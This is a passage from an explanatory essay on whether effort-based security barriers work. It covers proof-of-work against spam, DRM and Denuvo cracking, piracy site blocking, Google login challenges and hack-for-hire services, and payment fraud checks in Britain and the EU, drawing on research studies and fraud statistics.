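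Hashcash, the most widely known version, uses a function that turns any text into a random-looking number. The sender's computer runs the function on the recipient's address, the time and a trial value, changing the trial value until the result begins with enough zeros. Each extra zero required doubles the expected work if the result is in binary. The recipient checks the result by running the function once.

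In 2004 Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They began with spammers who buy their own computers. A machine cost up to $1 a day to run, and a spammer might want to earn another dollar from it. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per message and might do so again if spam became scarcer. At that price a spammer could make the $2 by sending 2,000 messages a day, so the puzzle had to take at least 43 seconds to keep each machine below that number.

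Spammers would buy fast machines, so a limit of 2,000 emails a day would have to be set for those. Even with the fairest puzzles available, fast machines were four times as quick as slow ones, which left honest users of slow machines with a limit of about 500. That is about eight times the 60 or so legitimate emails an average computer sent each day, excluding mailing lists.

Hijacked computers made the problem worse. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million of them, and that each would have to send 47,000 messages a day to keep spam at its 2004 level. To cut spam to 1% of legitimate email, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds per message, limiting each machine to 250 messages a day.

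Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with a day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Only 1.56% sent more than four times the average, but many sent their mail in a burst during the short time their computers were on. Spammers could solve puzzles all day and night, so a puzzle hard enough to hold them to 250 messages a day would have held everyone to about 11 an hour, which would have inconvenienced 13% of customers.

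Hijacking also turns much of the per-attempt cost back into a one-time cost. Herley cites prices of $100 to $180 per thousand hijacked machines in developed countries, so a million would cost at most $180,000. If each machine solved 250 puzzles a day for 30 days, the attacker would pay about 0.0024 cents per message, and the machines' owners would pay for the electricity. That is a small fraction of the 0.1 cents spammers once charged, but three times what the Storm campaign earned per message.

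Even so, a puzzle that imposed a limit of 250 messages would have cut spam from those machines by more than 99%. The scheme failed because the limit also applied to honest people, whose needs were far too close to the spammers' capacity. Laurie and Clayton thought a workable scheme would need a gap of many orders of magnitude between the two.

The main reply was to give suspicious senders harder puzzles. *When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006) proposed a 350-second puzzle for newcomers and for anyone with an email flagged as spam among their last 14, and a 10-second puzzle for everyone else. In a simulation with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of legitimate email, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message and honest senders 52. Honest senders averaged well over 10 seconds because each false alarm affected their next 14 emails, so they would face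 the harder puzzle about 13% of the time.

John Levine, an email consultant, thought the analysis was sound within its limits but argued in CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email* that spammers would adapt by looking up which hijacked machines had good reputations and sending from those. The owners of those machines might then have to wait six minutes to send each email. A commenter, Matthew Elvey, replied that only machines that sent a lot of legitimate mail would earn good reputations, and that their owners had the resources to keep them secure. Neither had data on this. Levine's other objection is harder to answer. If a scheme needs a good spam filter to decide who must do the work, it has much less to add to that filter.

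Other proposals gave the puzzle a smaller role. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed requiring the puzzle only for messages that already looked like spam. Adam Back, who invented hashcash, told Clayton in 2004 that he was using it to keep filters from rejecting legitimate mail, without requiring it from everyone. Liu acknowledged in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007) that proof-of-work had not been widely adopted against spam.

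Attackers can also get legitimate businesses to send messages for them. *Subscription Bombing* (2026) describes attackers who register a victim's email address with thousands of online services, which then flood the inbox with genuine subscription emails. If every message required solving a puzzle, the services would have to solve it. The attacker would only have to fill in the sign-up forms, so any barrier meant to make each attempt take more effort would have to be on those forms.

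### The attackers a small charge leaves behind

A charge on every message hardly affects targeted attackers, but they still have to find people worth attacking. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to cover costs. The attacker must therefore find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. If an attempt takes $100 of work, choosing people at random would cost $1 million per success, while succeeding once in 20 attempts would cost $2,000 per success. A five-cent charge per attempt would add one dollar to the $2,000.

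Herley therefore suggested making good targets harder to recognise. For example, banks could create decoy accounts that hold no money and waste attackers' time. Herley's analysis covers only crime for money, and this approach makes no difference to an attacker who has already chosen a victim, such as a spy who wants one minister's email. It also gives little protection to people who are obviously valuable targets, such as a finance director whose name and job title appear on a company's website.

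Mass attackers often face a per-victim cost too, once they try to turn access into money. Software can steal bank passwords by the million, but banks reverse most fraudulent transfers when they discover them. Thieves therefore need "money mules", people who receive a stolen payment and forward it in a way the bank can't reverse. A mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to bounce. Herley thinks the shortage of mules, rather than the difficulty of stealing passwords, limits the business and explains why stolen logins reportedly sell for a tiny fraction of the balances they unlock.

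## What did digital rights management stop, and what did it fail to stop?

Anyone who downloads an unlocked film can watch it, whereas a stolen bank password is worth little until a money mule turns it into cash. Publishers use DRM to keep unlocked copies from appearing, and economists have measured what happened to sales when DRM failed or publishers gave it up.

DRM relies on encryption. Anyone can copy an encrypted film, but nobody can watch it without the right key. A paying customer has to be able to watch the film, but a customer with direct access to the key could make unlocked copies. Seltzer (2010) explains in *The Imperfect Is the Enemy of the Good* that publishers therefore hide the key in a player or program that shows the film but blocks copying. Encryption protects a private message well because an eavesdropper never gets the key, whereas a customer who wants to copy a film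 protected by DRM has the key at home inside a machine and can spend as long as he likes trying to extract it.

Even if the player is secure, the signal from it to the television also needs encryption, and somebody can still point a camera at the screen. In 2005 the Motion Picture Academy sent its awards voters 6,000 special players for watching films before their DVD release. The restrictions annoyed the voters, and copies leaked anyway. Seltzer also cites a study that traced more than three-quarters of the film leaks it examined to insiders. DRM can't stop an employee from copying a film before it is encrypted.

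### "Keeping honest people honest"

Film and record companies have often conceded that experts will break DRM, but defended it as a way to "keep honest people honest". Doctorow's 2004 lecture at Microsoft quoted Felten's reply that keeping an honest user honest is like keeping a tall user tall. Honest people weren't going to copy the film in the first place. In *DRM Wars*, a 2006 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten wrote that every worthwhile song, film and television show was already on file-sharing networks. Policymakers who still believed in DRM, he wrote, had accepted "vague talk about speedbumps and keeping honest people honest".

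Bruce Boyden, a lawyer who had represented entertainment companies, objected in the comments that people lock their doors even though door locks are also easy to defeat. Another reader, Bryan Feir, answered that the best burglars are probably nowhere near your house, but a song's protection has to withstand the best programmer anywhere in the world who is willing to take the risk.

Boyden then pointed out that people who buy stolen goods don't pick locks either, yet most people still buy a sofa from a shop rather than off the back of a truck. DRM might likewise push copying into a black market that ordinary customers avoid, though Boyden admitted this would work less well if customers stopped seeing that market as disreputable. Felten replied that the burden of proof was on those who claimed DRM reduced copying.

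The industry's phrase that DRM "keeps honest people honest" makes more sense if "honest" describes casual abusers, who pay only when copying is hard. Whether DRM is worth having then depends on how many such customers there are and how easily they can find an unlocked copy. The results were quite different for films, music and games.

### DVDs

Film studios began selling DVDs in 1997 with an encryption scheme that all licensed players shared. In 1999 a few programmers, including the Norwegian teenager Jon Lech Johansen, broke it through one company's software player, and a free program for decrypting discs soon spread online. The studios could not move to a stronger scheme without making discs that existing players couldn't read. From then on the encryption did little to limit the supply of pirated films, yet DVD sales kept growing for several years. Most customers evidently had reasons to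 buy discs even when the films could be copied.

The broken encryption still restrained electronics companies. Anyone who wanted to sell a DVD player needed a licence, which limited what the player could do. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), an American law of 1998, banned tools for getting round the encryption. In 2009 a federal court blocked RealNetworks, a software company, from selling a program that saved DVDs to a computer's hard disk, although by then anybody could download a free program that did much the same.

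Music CDs had no encryption, so companies could build products around them without asking permission. Seltzer gives the example of the Squeezebox, a small company's device for playing a computer's music collection through a stereo. Customers wrote extra features for it and shared them. Similar products could not develop as freely around films, and Seltzer considers this the main harm DRM does. The DVD scheme did little to stop anonymous copiers, but it was a strong barrier to identifiable companies with something to lose in court.

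### Music

When record companies began selling downloads, they added DRM to them but kept selling the same songs unlocked on CD. Anyone could copy a CD and put it online, so locking the downloads hardly affected the supply of pirated songs. It did affect paying customers, who might find that a song from one company's shop wouldn't play on another company's device, a restriction that pirated copies didn't have.

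*Removal of restrictions can decrease music piracy* (Vernik, Purohit and Desai, 2011) studies this trade-off with a mathematical model. In the model, DRM makes piracy harder but also makes the legal product worse for people who never meant to copy anything, so removing it can reduce piracy. A model only shows that this is possible, but the record companies soon provided a test.

EMI dropped DRM from its downloads in 2007, and the other three major labels had followed by early 2009. In *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, Zhang (2014) used this gap as a natural experiment, comparing labels that had dropped DRM with labels that still used it. Download sales were growing anyway, and this method removes the growth the labels had in common, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited to DRM's removal. The sample covered 5,864 albums by 634 artists, according to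 Boing Boing's *Study shows removing DRM increased music sales*.

Digital sales rose by 10% when a label removed DRM. Lower-selling albums gained 30%, while top sellers gained nothing. TorrentFreak's *What Piracy?* described an early draft of the study, in which older albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies gained 41%. Lower-selling albums may have gained more because sharing helps people discover music they haven't heard of, and most people already know the hits.

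The 10% may overstate the gain to the whole industry. If some customers bought an unlocked EMI album instead of a locked one from Sony, the comparison would count Sony's loss as part of EMI's advantage. But there is no sign that the labels that dropped DRM lost sales, as they should have if it had been preventing much piracy. This is what one would expect when every song is already available unlocked on a disc.

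### Denuvo

Computer games are the best case for DRM. Denuvo, an Austrian company, sells protection that mixes hundreds of hidden checks into a game's code. Removing them takes specialised work on each game, so a crack for one game doesn't work on another. But once someone has cracked a game, everyone else can use that crack.

Few people had the skill to crack Denuvo. PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* (2016) reported that Denuvo had "effectively paused global piracy" of the games that used it. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, crackers were again releasing games on their first day by 2017, but new versions of Denuvo then forced them back to weeks or months per game. Between 2020 and 2025, apparently only two crackers worked on it, first Empress and then voices38, so the millions of people who might have wanted a free copy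 depended on them.

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue this delay protected in *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (Entertainment Computing). Volckmann studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the largest PC game store, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Crackers broke some within days and others only after months or not at all.

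Comparing cracked and uncracked games could mislead if crackers chose the most popular games first. But Volckmann found that neither a game's price nor its user ratings predicted how soon it would be cracked, as Heise's *Games* reported. If the timing is close to random, a game cracked in its third week can be compared with similar games that were still uncracked at the same age, and the difference in their later revenue is probably due to the crack.

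Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue, a crack after six weeks cost about 5%, and a crack after twelve weeks cost close to zero. More than half the games went uncracked for that long, so the typical publisher lost almost nothing to piracy.

A simple model comes close to all three figures. Suppose a game's weekly revenue halves every three weeks, and a crack takes away a fifth of whatever revenue is still to come. For a game that would otherwise earn $10 million, the results are:

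| When the crack appears | Revenue still to come | Share of total revenue lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 100% | 20% | $2,000,000 |
| After 3 weeks | 50% | 10% | $1,000,000 |
| After 6 weeks | 25% | 5% | $500,000 |
| After 12 weeks | 6% | 1.25% | $125,000 |

Delay is valuable here because the protected product loses its value so quickly. Twelve weeks after launch, most of the people who would pay full price have already done so. A bank account doesn't lose its value this way, so a thief who is delayed for twelve weeks can still profit from robbing it if nobody has caught him by then.

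How long a publisher should keep Denuvo also depends on the fee, which is roughly $25,000 a month per game, plus other charges, according to leaked documents and industry estimates reported in Outlook Respawn's *Is Denuvo's Anti-Piracy Era Coming to an End*. In the model, if crackers would break an unprotected game at once, the first four weeks of protection save the $10 million game about $1.2 million. The fifth four-week period saves about $30,000, but the sixth saves only $12,000, which is less than the fee, so the publisher should stop paying after the fifth. For a game that earns $1 million, the publisher should stop after the second. Publishers seem to reason in much the same way. McNally (2026) notes in *Denuvo strikes back at prominent cracker 'voices38'* that publishers often quietly remove Denuvo a couple of months after launch. Volckmann sees little justification for keeping it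 beyond three months, especially as many players dislike it.

Denuvo often protected games for the few months their publishers needed, although Felten had thought that DRM was very weak protection and seldom lasted that long.

The estimates are less certain than the percentages suggest. Steam doesn't publish sales, so Volckmann inferred revenue from the number of user reviews and players. Every game in the sample also had Denuvo at launch. Some players refuse to buy a game because it has Denuvo, or believe that Denuvo slows the game down, and comparing only protected games can't show how many sales are lost this way. The 20% is the loss from an early crack, which may be more than a publisher gains by buying Denuvo.

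Even so, the study helps settle the argument about honest people. A game cracked in its first week still earns about 80% of what it would have earned uncracked. That money comes from buyers who could have had the game for free but paid anyway, out of honesty or because buying was easier. DRM made no difference to them. The other 20% would have come from people who pay only when there is no free copy. Boyden was right that such people exist, and for a large game they are worth millions of dollars, but Felten was also right that DRM doesn't make them pay once an unlocked copy is easy to find.

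### The cracks of 2026

VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing 'cracks' for 26 games* (2026) reports that people in the piracy community created a general bypass for Denuvo at the end of 2025. Pirates could then play protected games on the day of release, without waiting for an expert to crack each one.

The bypass required users to switch off Windows security features, and many didn't want to. They preferred traditional cracks, which work with those features left on, and voices38 kept supplying them. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that the pace increased over the summer of 2026, with cracks for five games released on a single day in September. A release-day bypass that deters some pirates probably costs a publisher less than the 20% in Volckmann's study, but the publisher loses that protection if a traditional crack arrives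 soon afterwards.

On 14 September 2026 Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games, including old titles such as FIFA 20 and recent ones such as Resident Evil Requiem. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it relied on the DMCA's ban on circumvention. Denuvo didn't know who voices38 was, and could list only a Discord ID, a Reddit account and seven Steam profiles. VGC reported that voices38 replied on Reddit, "All is fine. Everything will continue as normal."

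DenuvOwO, a group known for the general bypass, took the lawsuit more seriously. Two weeks later it announced that it was giving up, according to *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026). TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026) reports that a member had cited legal action as a concern.

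In October the court let Denuvo demand information from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company behind Steam, but only after Denuvo cut its 46 requests to nine (Frank, 2026, *Denuvo gegen Voices38*). The demands produced nothing useful. One of the Steam accounts disappeared on the day the court approved them, Reddit refused to hand anything over, and Discord didn't have enough data to help. On 26 November, with new cracks still appearing, Denuvo asked for more time, until 15 March 2027, to pursue internet providers and a cryptocurrency exchange (Sobiraj, 2026, *Denuvo versus voices38*).

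So far the lawsuit has scared off DenuvOwO but has not stopped the defendant, much as a critic of effort-based barriers would predict. It may still have been worth the expense. Most of the 26 games in the complaint were several years old, and a crack of FIFA 20 can cost its publisher very little now. A bypass that works on release day threatens sales in the weeks when a game earns most of its money. If DenuvOwO's departure makes such bypasses rarer, Denuvo may have gained more from that than it would have from stopping many of the cracks in its complaint. However, other people may take over the group's work, and they can start from what it learned.

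### Blocking piracy sites

Copyright owners can also make unlocked copies harder to find, without changing the lock. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three occasions when British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. It compared heavy users of those sites with people who had used them less, before and after each block.

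In 2012 the internet providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, then the best-known piracy site. Its users went to other piracy sites or got round the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's connection, instead of turning to legal services. When the providers blocked 19 sites in 2013 and 53 in 2014, piracy fell and affected users made more use of legal subscription services. That use rose by between 7% and 12% after the 2014 block.

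For somebody who already had a VPN, a block on 53 sites was no harder to bypass than a block on one. The larger blocks worked on people who would otherwise have switched to another site. When one site was blocked, they could find another in about a minute, but when dozens were blocked, they might try several dead links first. Netflix had also opened in Britain in January 2012, so by the later blocks they had a cheap alternative that was becoming well known. Site blocking is a good example of a speedbump in Felten's sense, because it makes a modest difference to casual users if enough of the alternative sites are also blocked and a better service is available.

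### What cheap legal services did

The effects of DRM on sales are easily confused with the effects of a good shop. A few cases allow a cleaner comparison because only one of the two changed.

In December 2007 the television network NBC removed its programmes from Apple's iTunes shop. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, compared piracy of NBC's programmes with piracy of other networks' programmes, which stayed on iTunes. Piracy of NBC's programmes rose by about 11% relative to the others, although NBC had not weakened any copy protection. Sales of NBC's DVDs didn't change, so people who could no longer buy the programmes on iTunes don't seem to have bought discs instead.

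When the music labels removed DRM from songs but kept selling them in the same shops, sales went up by 10%. When a game protected by Denuvo is cracked, the shop and the price also stay the same, but revenue falls by as much as a fifth. The results probably differ because unlocked copies of songs were available on CD from the start, while a new game with Denuvo may have no unlocked copy for its first weeks. DRM can protect sales during that time, but a good legal service is much more important afterwards.

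Later services such as Spotify and Netflix also use DRM, but most subscribers never notice it, because they pay for access and don't expect to keep anything. The DRM mainly stops subscribers from saving hundreds of albums in a month and keeping them after cancelling. Felten had noticed in *DRM Wars* that defenders of DRM were already moving from piracy to other arguments, such as its usefulness for charging different customers different prices. Subscriptions are an example, since renting a song for a month costs much less than owning it.

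Cheap legal services have not ended piracy. The tracking company MUSO counted about 216 billion visits to piracy sites in 2024, roughly 6% fewer than the year before. Television accounted for nearly half of the visits and music for only about 6%. Part of the difference is probably that music fans can find almost everything on one subscription, while television viewers may need four or five. But watching a television series also takes many more visits than downloading an album, and visit counts are a poor measure of lost sales.

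### Copying in bulk

The people who profit most from piracy seldom need to break DRM themselves. In 2024 a jury in Las Vegas convicted five men of running Jetflicks, a subscription service that the US Justice Department said had a larger catalogue than Netflix, Hulu, Vudu and Amazon Prime combined. The operators used software that automatically found and downloaded new episodes from pirate sites. Other people had already unlocked each episode, so stronger encryption would have affected Jetflicks only if it had stopped all of those people.

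A bulk copier can also take a whole catalogue directly. In December 2025 Anna's Archive, a pirate library known mainly for books, announced that it had copied about 86 million songs from Spotify, which by its own estimate made up 99.6% of listening on the service. Spotify confirmed that someone had bypassed its DRM to access some of its audio files. The same DRM still prevents ordinary subscribers from keeping an album after they cancel, so it stops most users even though it failed to stop one determined group.

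AI companies wanted books in similar quantities to train their language models. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, according to a 2025 ruling by the federal judge William Alsup. Like Jetflicks, it used collections that others had assembled, so it didn't have to break the locks on individual e-books. Alsup held that training a model on books was lawful but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. At $20 a copy, buying those books would have cost less than $10 million.

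A penalty of 150 times the purchase price deters copying far more than any e-book lock does, and it falls on the well-funded copiers that DRM fails to stop. Anthropic had already begun buying printed books and scanning them, which Judge Alsup held to be lawful. But the penalty works only when the copier is a company that a court can find and that can pay, and Denuvo has been unable to learn the name of the person it is suing.

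## Do extra checks stop account theft and payment fraud?

An email account stays valuable to a thief for as long as its owner uses it, whereas a new game needs protection from copying for about three months. A thief who gets into the account can read years of messages and reset the owner's passwords for other services. Large providers therefore ask for extra proof of identity when a sign-in looks suspicious, such as when it comes from a country where the owner has never signed in.

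In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (2019), Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues at Google and New York University measured how well extra login checks worked against over 350,000 attempts to break into Google accounts between February and May 2018. About 300,000 came from bots, automated programs that try leaked or guessed passwords on millions of accounts. Another 50,867 came from criminals who had collected passwords through bulk phishing, and 453 came from attackers who had singled out 214 particular accounts.

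The table shows the share of attempts that each check stopped. An attempt counts as stopped if the attacker gave a wrong answer, gave up or skipped the check.

| Check | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the place of the last sign-in | 100% | 10% | Too few cases |
| Entering a code sent to any phone | 100% | 45% | Too few cases |
| Entering a code texted to the owner's phone | 100% | 96% | 76% |
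| Tapping "Yes" on a prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Using a physical security key | 100% | 100% | 100% (two attacks) |

Text-message codes stopped every bot and all but 4% of the phishers, but targeted attackers got past them nearly a quarter of the time. Critics of effort-based barriers would expect this pattern, but a check that stops three-quarters of determined attempts is still well worth having. Doerfler and colleagues warn that some bots may only have been testing whether a password still worked and never tried to pass the check, so bots may be more capable than these results suggest.

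The weakest checks rely on something a phisher can easily get. A phisher can use a fake login page to ask victims where they last signed in, and most victims know. A code sent to any phone only shows that the person signing in has a phone, much like the sign-up check that SIM farms defeat.

Prompts probably work better than texted codes because they show what type of device is trying to sign in and where it is. Someone in Leeds who sees a sign-in from another continent can refuse it, whereas a text message usually contains only the code. A thief can also persuade a phone company to transfer the victim's number to a new SIM card, which gives him the codes but not the prompts.

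If Google demanded one of these checks at every sign-in, many honest users would fail. In an experiment with people on familiar devices or networks, only 35% passed a prompt and 45% a text-message check, although a skip button that appeared after five seconds lowered both figures. According to Google's *New research* (2019), 38% of users didn't have access to their phone when challenged. Over 97% still got into their accounts within a short time. By reserving the checks for suspicious sign-ins, Google avoids much of the problem that made proof-of-work fail for email, where honest people would have had to do the same work as spammers.

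### Why a security key differs from a code

A fake login page can relay a text-message code to the real site, but not a usable response from a security key, because the browser gives the key the address it is connected to and the response works only for that address. More convincing messages therefore help a criminal collect more codes, but even a victim who is fooled can't hand over a key response that works on the real site.

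The 100% figures alone are weak evidence for this, because the margins of error are 25 percentage points for bots and 28 for bulk phishing, and the targeted figure is based on two attacks. How the key works is a much better reason for confidence. Google also reported that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. Exclusive use matters because a thief can ignore the key if the account also accepts a text-message code.

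### What a targeted attack costs

Some targeted attackers will work for anyone with a few hundred dollars. In *Hack for Hire*, a companion study by the University of California, San Diego, and Google, Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues posed as customers and asked 27 services to break into 34 Gmail accounts. The accounts belonged to invented people, each with a website, a Facebook profile and a mailbox full of altered emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. All the accounts used text-message codes.

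Ten services never replied. Twelve replied but made no attempt, including three that were scams. Only five attacked the accounts, and three of those logged in. The attackers typically sent about ten emails over up to 25 days, posing as Google, a bank, a government body or one of the victim's associates. The researchers typed passwords and codes into the fake pages themselves, so the experiment shows that these services could relay a code but doesn't measure how often they would fool a real person.

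The codes made stealing accounts more expensive. One service first used a page that collected only the password, but Google's request for a code stopped the attempt. The service then asked the customer for the victim's phone number and sent new messages leading to a page that also collected the code. It had advertised a price of $123 but eventually charged $383. Another service raised its advertised price for Gmail accounts from $123 at the start of 2017 to $384 in October 2018.

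Most of the services charged only if they succeeded, so a customer would hire one only if getting into the account was worth at least the price. Someone willing to pay at most $200 to read a former partner's email would give up at $383, but a business rival who expected to gain thousands would not.

Google then looked for real victims of the three successful services and found 372 accounts that the services had targeted over seven months. The attackers produced a valid text-message code for 34% of these accounts. This is higher than the 24% of individual checks that targeted attackers passed in the larger study, probably because the attackers made repeated attempts, with a median of seven per account.

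If each try had an independent 24% chance of success, seven tries would succeed 85% of the time. The two samples differ, but the gap between 85% and 34% suggests that repeated tries helped much less than they would if everyone were equally easy to fool. Some people probably never entered the code, no matter how many messages they received.

These services attacked an average of 13 accounts a week, while ordinary phishing kits affected more than 12 million users a year. Google estimated that only one user in a million faced the level of risk these services posed. Text-message codes therefore suited most people well in 2018, but not a journalist or campaign manager whose messages someone would pay to read.

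Since then, criminals have built the relay technique into ready-made phishing kits, which they rent to people who couldn't write one themselves. Many of these kits also steal the token that keeps a browser signed in, so the thief doesn't need a second code later. The 96% figure for bulk phishing predates the spread of these kits, and text-message codes probably stop a smaller share now. Security keys still defeat the relay, and many phones and laptops can now do the same job with passkeys, which don't require a separate device.

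A security key can't protect an account if a thief already controls the owner's computer. One service that Mirian and colleagues hired sent a program for taking over the victim's computer remotely. The attack failed, but such a program could let a thief use the account after the owner signed in, whatever check the owner had passed.

### Chip cards and online shopping

A payment card's magnetic stripe gives a shop's card reader the same data every time, so a criminal who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip holds a secret key that never leaves the card and uses it to produce a new code for each payment, so nobody can use a recording of one payment to make another.

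Losses from counterfeit British cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, says these losses have been declining since 2008 and credits the chip. Criminals still copy the magnetic stripe, but they typically have to use the fake card in a country whose machines don't require a chip.

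The chip does nothing when a thief types a stolen card number into a website. This kind of fraud cost £432.3 million in 2016 and £423.5 million in 2025, or 71% of all losses on British cards. Some counterfeiters surely moved online when the chip made cards harder to copy. But customers also moved their shopping online, so this fraud would probably have grown even if no counterfeiters had switched.

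Banks now often ask online shoppers to confirm a payment with a one-time passcode. UK Finance reports that criminals get past this by tricking customers into revealing the codes, but it credits the extra check with reducing the average loss. Between 2016 and 2025, the average loss per case of online card fraud fell from £300 to £132, while the number of cases rose from 1.4 million to 3.2 million.

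This is the opposite of the thousand-abuser example, where making each attempt harder left only the larger thefts. One likely reason is that banks don't ask for a code every time and often exempt small payments, so a thief can avoid the check by making many small purchases instead of a few large ones. The total stolen has barely changed, but more than twice as many cards are affected, and somebody has to cancel each one.

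### Strong customer authentication

The European Union requires such checks by law. Under the rule, called strong customer authentication, a customer must usually prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or a physical feature, such as a fingerprint.

The latest joint report by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, which covers the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), found that card payments were generally less prone to fraud when they went through strong authentication (EBA, 2025). Card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area, where the law doesn't require strong authentication and shops often don't use it.

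The check may not account for that whole difference, because criminals may also prefer foreign shops for other reasons. Cyprus's central bank found that card fraud was about 24 times as likely in cross-border payments as in domestic ones. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports that the bank blamed both too little cooperation between payment companies and differences in regulation.

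The benefit of strong authentication was less clear for bank transfers. Total payment fraud in the area rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024. Transfer fraud grew 24% to €2.5 billion, while card fraud grew 4% to €1.3 billion, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report*. Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit €2.5bn* (2025) reports that more than half of the transfer fraud by value came from criminals who manipulated the payer.

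In these cases a customer enters the correct password, approves the payment on their own phone and sends the money to a criminal. Strong authentication doesn't stop the payment because it checks that the right person is making it, and they are. A security key would not help either, since the customer is on the bank's real website. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent transfers in 2024.

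### Checking the payee's name

British banks try to catch some of these payments by comparing the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account. They warn the customer if the two don't match, and may also show messages about common scams. Suppose a criminal posing as a house buyer's solicitor emails the buyer new account details for the deposit. If the account isn't in the solicitor's name, the buyer gets a warning before the money leaves.

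UK Finance separates scams in which an impostor diverts a payment meant for someone else from scams in which the victim pays the intended person, who is a fraudster. The published shares allow a rough comparison with 2020, when the largest banks introduced the name check.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the customer did not authorise | £784 million | £703 million |
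| Authorised payments diverted to an impostor | Over £210 million | £139 million |
| Authorised payments to a dishonest payee | Under £210 million | £437 million |
| Total | £1,205 million | £1,280 million |

Losses to impostors fell by at least a third, while losses to dishonest payees more than doubled. Checking the payee's name does little to stop a fake investment fund whose account is in the name the victim expects. UK Finance also says people who trust the payee are likely to ignore warnings, and these scams often start with small payments that don't look unusual.

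Some impostors may have switched to selling fake investments, an example of displacement. But losses to dishonest payees rose by more than twice as much as losses to impostors fell, so switching would explain the whole rise only if those who switched now stole far more than before. Much of the growth probably came from new fraud.

The shift continued in the first half of 2026, when losses from authorised payments rose by 22% to £316 million and unauthorised losses fell by 2% to £343.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). The consumer group Which? points to sharp increases in fraudulent transfers abroad and between accounts at the same bank, which Britain's reimbursement rules don't cover.

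Banks across the euro area have had to check payees' names since 9 October 2025, but it is too early to see the effect. Austria's central bank, the OeNB (2026), put losses from all cashless payment fraud at €45.2 million in the first half of 2025, €70 million in the second half and €50.8 million in the first half of 2026. The last figure is 27% lower than in the previous half-year but 12% higher than a year earlier.

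### Months of work for one victim

In the British figures, the average loss also varies widely by type of scam. In a purchase scam, the victim pays for something that never arrives, such as a phone or a concert ticket. These scams made up 71% of authorised fraud cases in 2025 but only 20% of losses, with an average of £671 per case. Investment scams made up 6% of cases and 38% of losses. They cost victims £221.5 million, the most ever recorded, or nearly £14,900 per case.

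An investment scam can take months. A stranger starts a friendly conversation online, mentions a profitable investment after a few weeks, and sends a link to a trading site where the victim's money seems to grow. The site may let the victim withdraw a small sum at first. Once the victim trusts it, the stranger encourages larger payments, and the victim loses the money. UK Finance notes that some victims take years to realise what has happened, so part of the record losses for 2025 came from scams that began earlier.

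Criminal organisations run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many of the workers are trafficking victims. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office cited estimates that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia were forced to work in online scams. The US government estimated that Americans lost at least $10 billion in 2024 to scam operations based in the region.

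If it costs £1,000 a month to keep one worker in a scam compound, the average British victim loses enough to cover that worker for more than a year. A bank's warning adds perhaps two minutes to a scam that has already taken three months, and the scammer can spend them telling the victim what to click.

Experience with banking doesn't reliably protect people either. In 2023 Shan Hanes, the chief executive of a small Kansas bank, embezzled $47.1 million and sent it to cryptocurrency scammers who had convinced him that he was investing, and the bank collapsed. Hanes was in charge of the people who were supposed to question large transfers.

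Fraudsters can also put a lot of work into defrauding one company. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer and asked for secret transactions. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totaling HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million.

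Nobody outside the gang knows what the Arup fraud cost to prepare. If it cost $100,000 and one in twenty such attempts succeeds, the motivation threshold is $2 million, and the gang took almost thirteen times that. The video call reassured the employee because faking several colleagues at once used to be very hard, but the gang had good reason to put in the work to get past this effort-based barrier.

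### Would losses have been higher without the checks?

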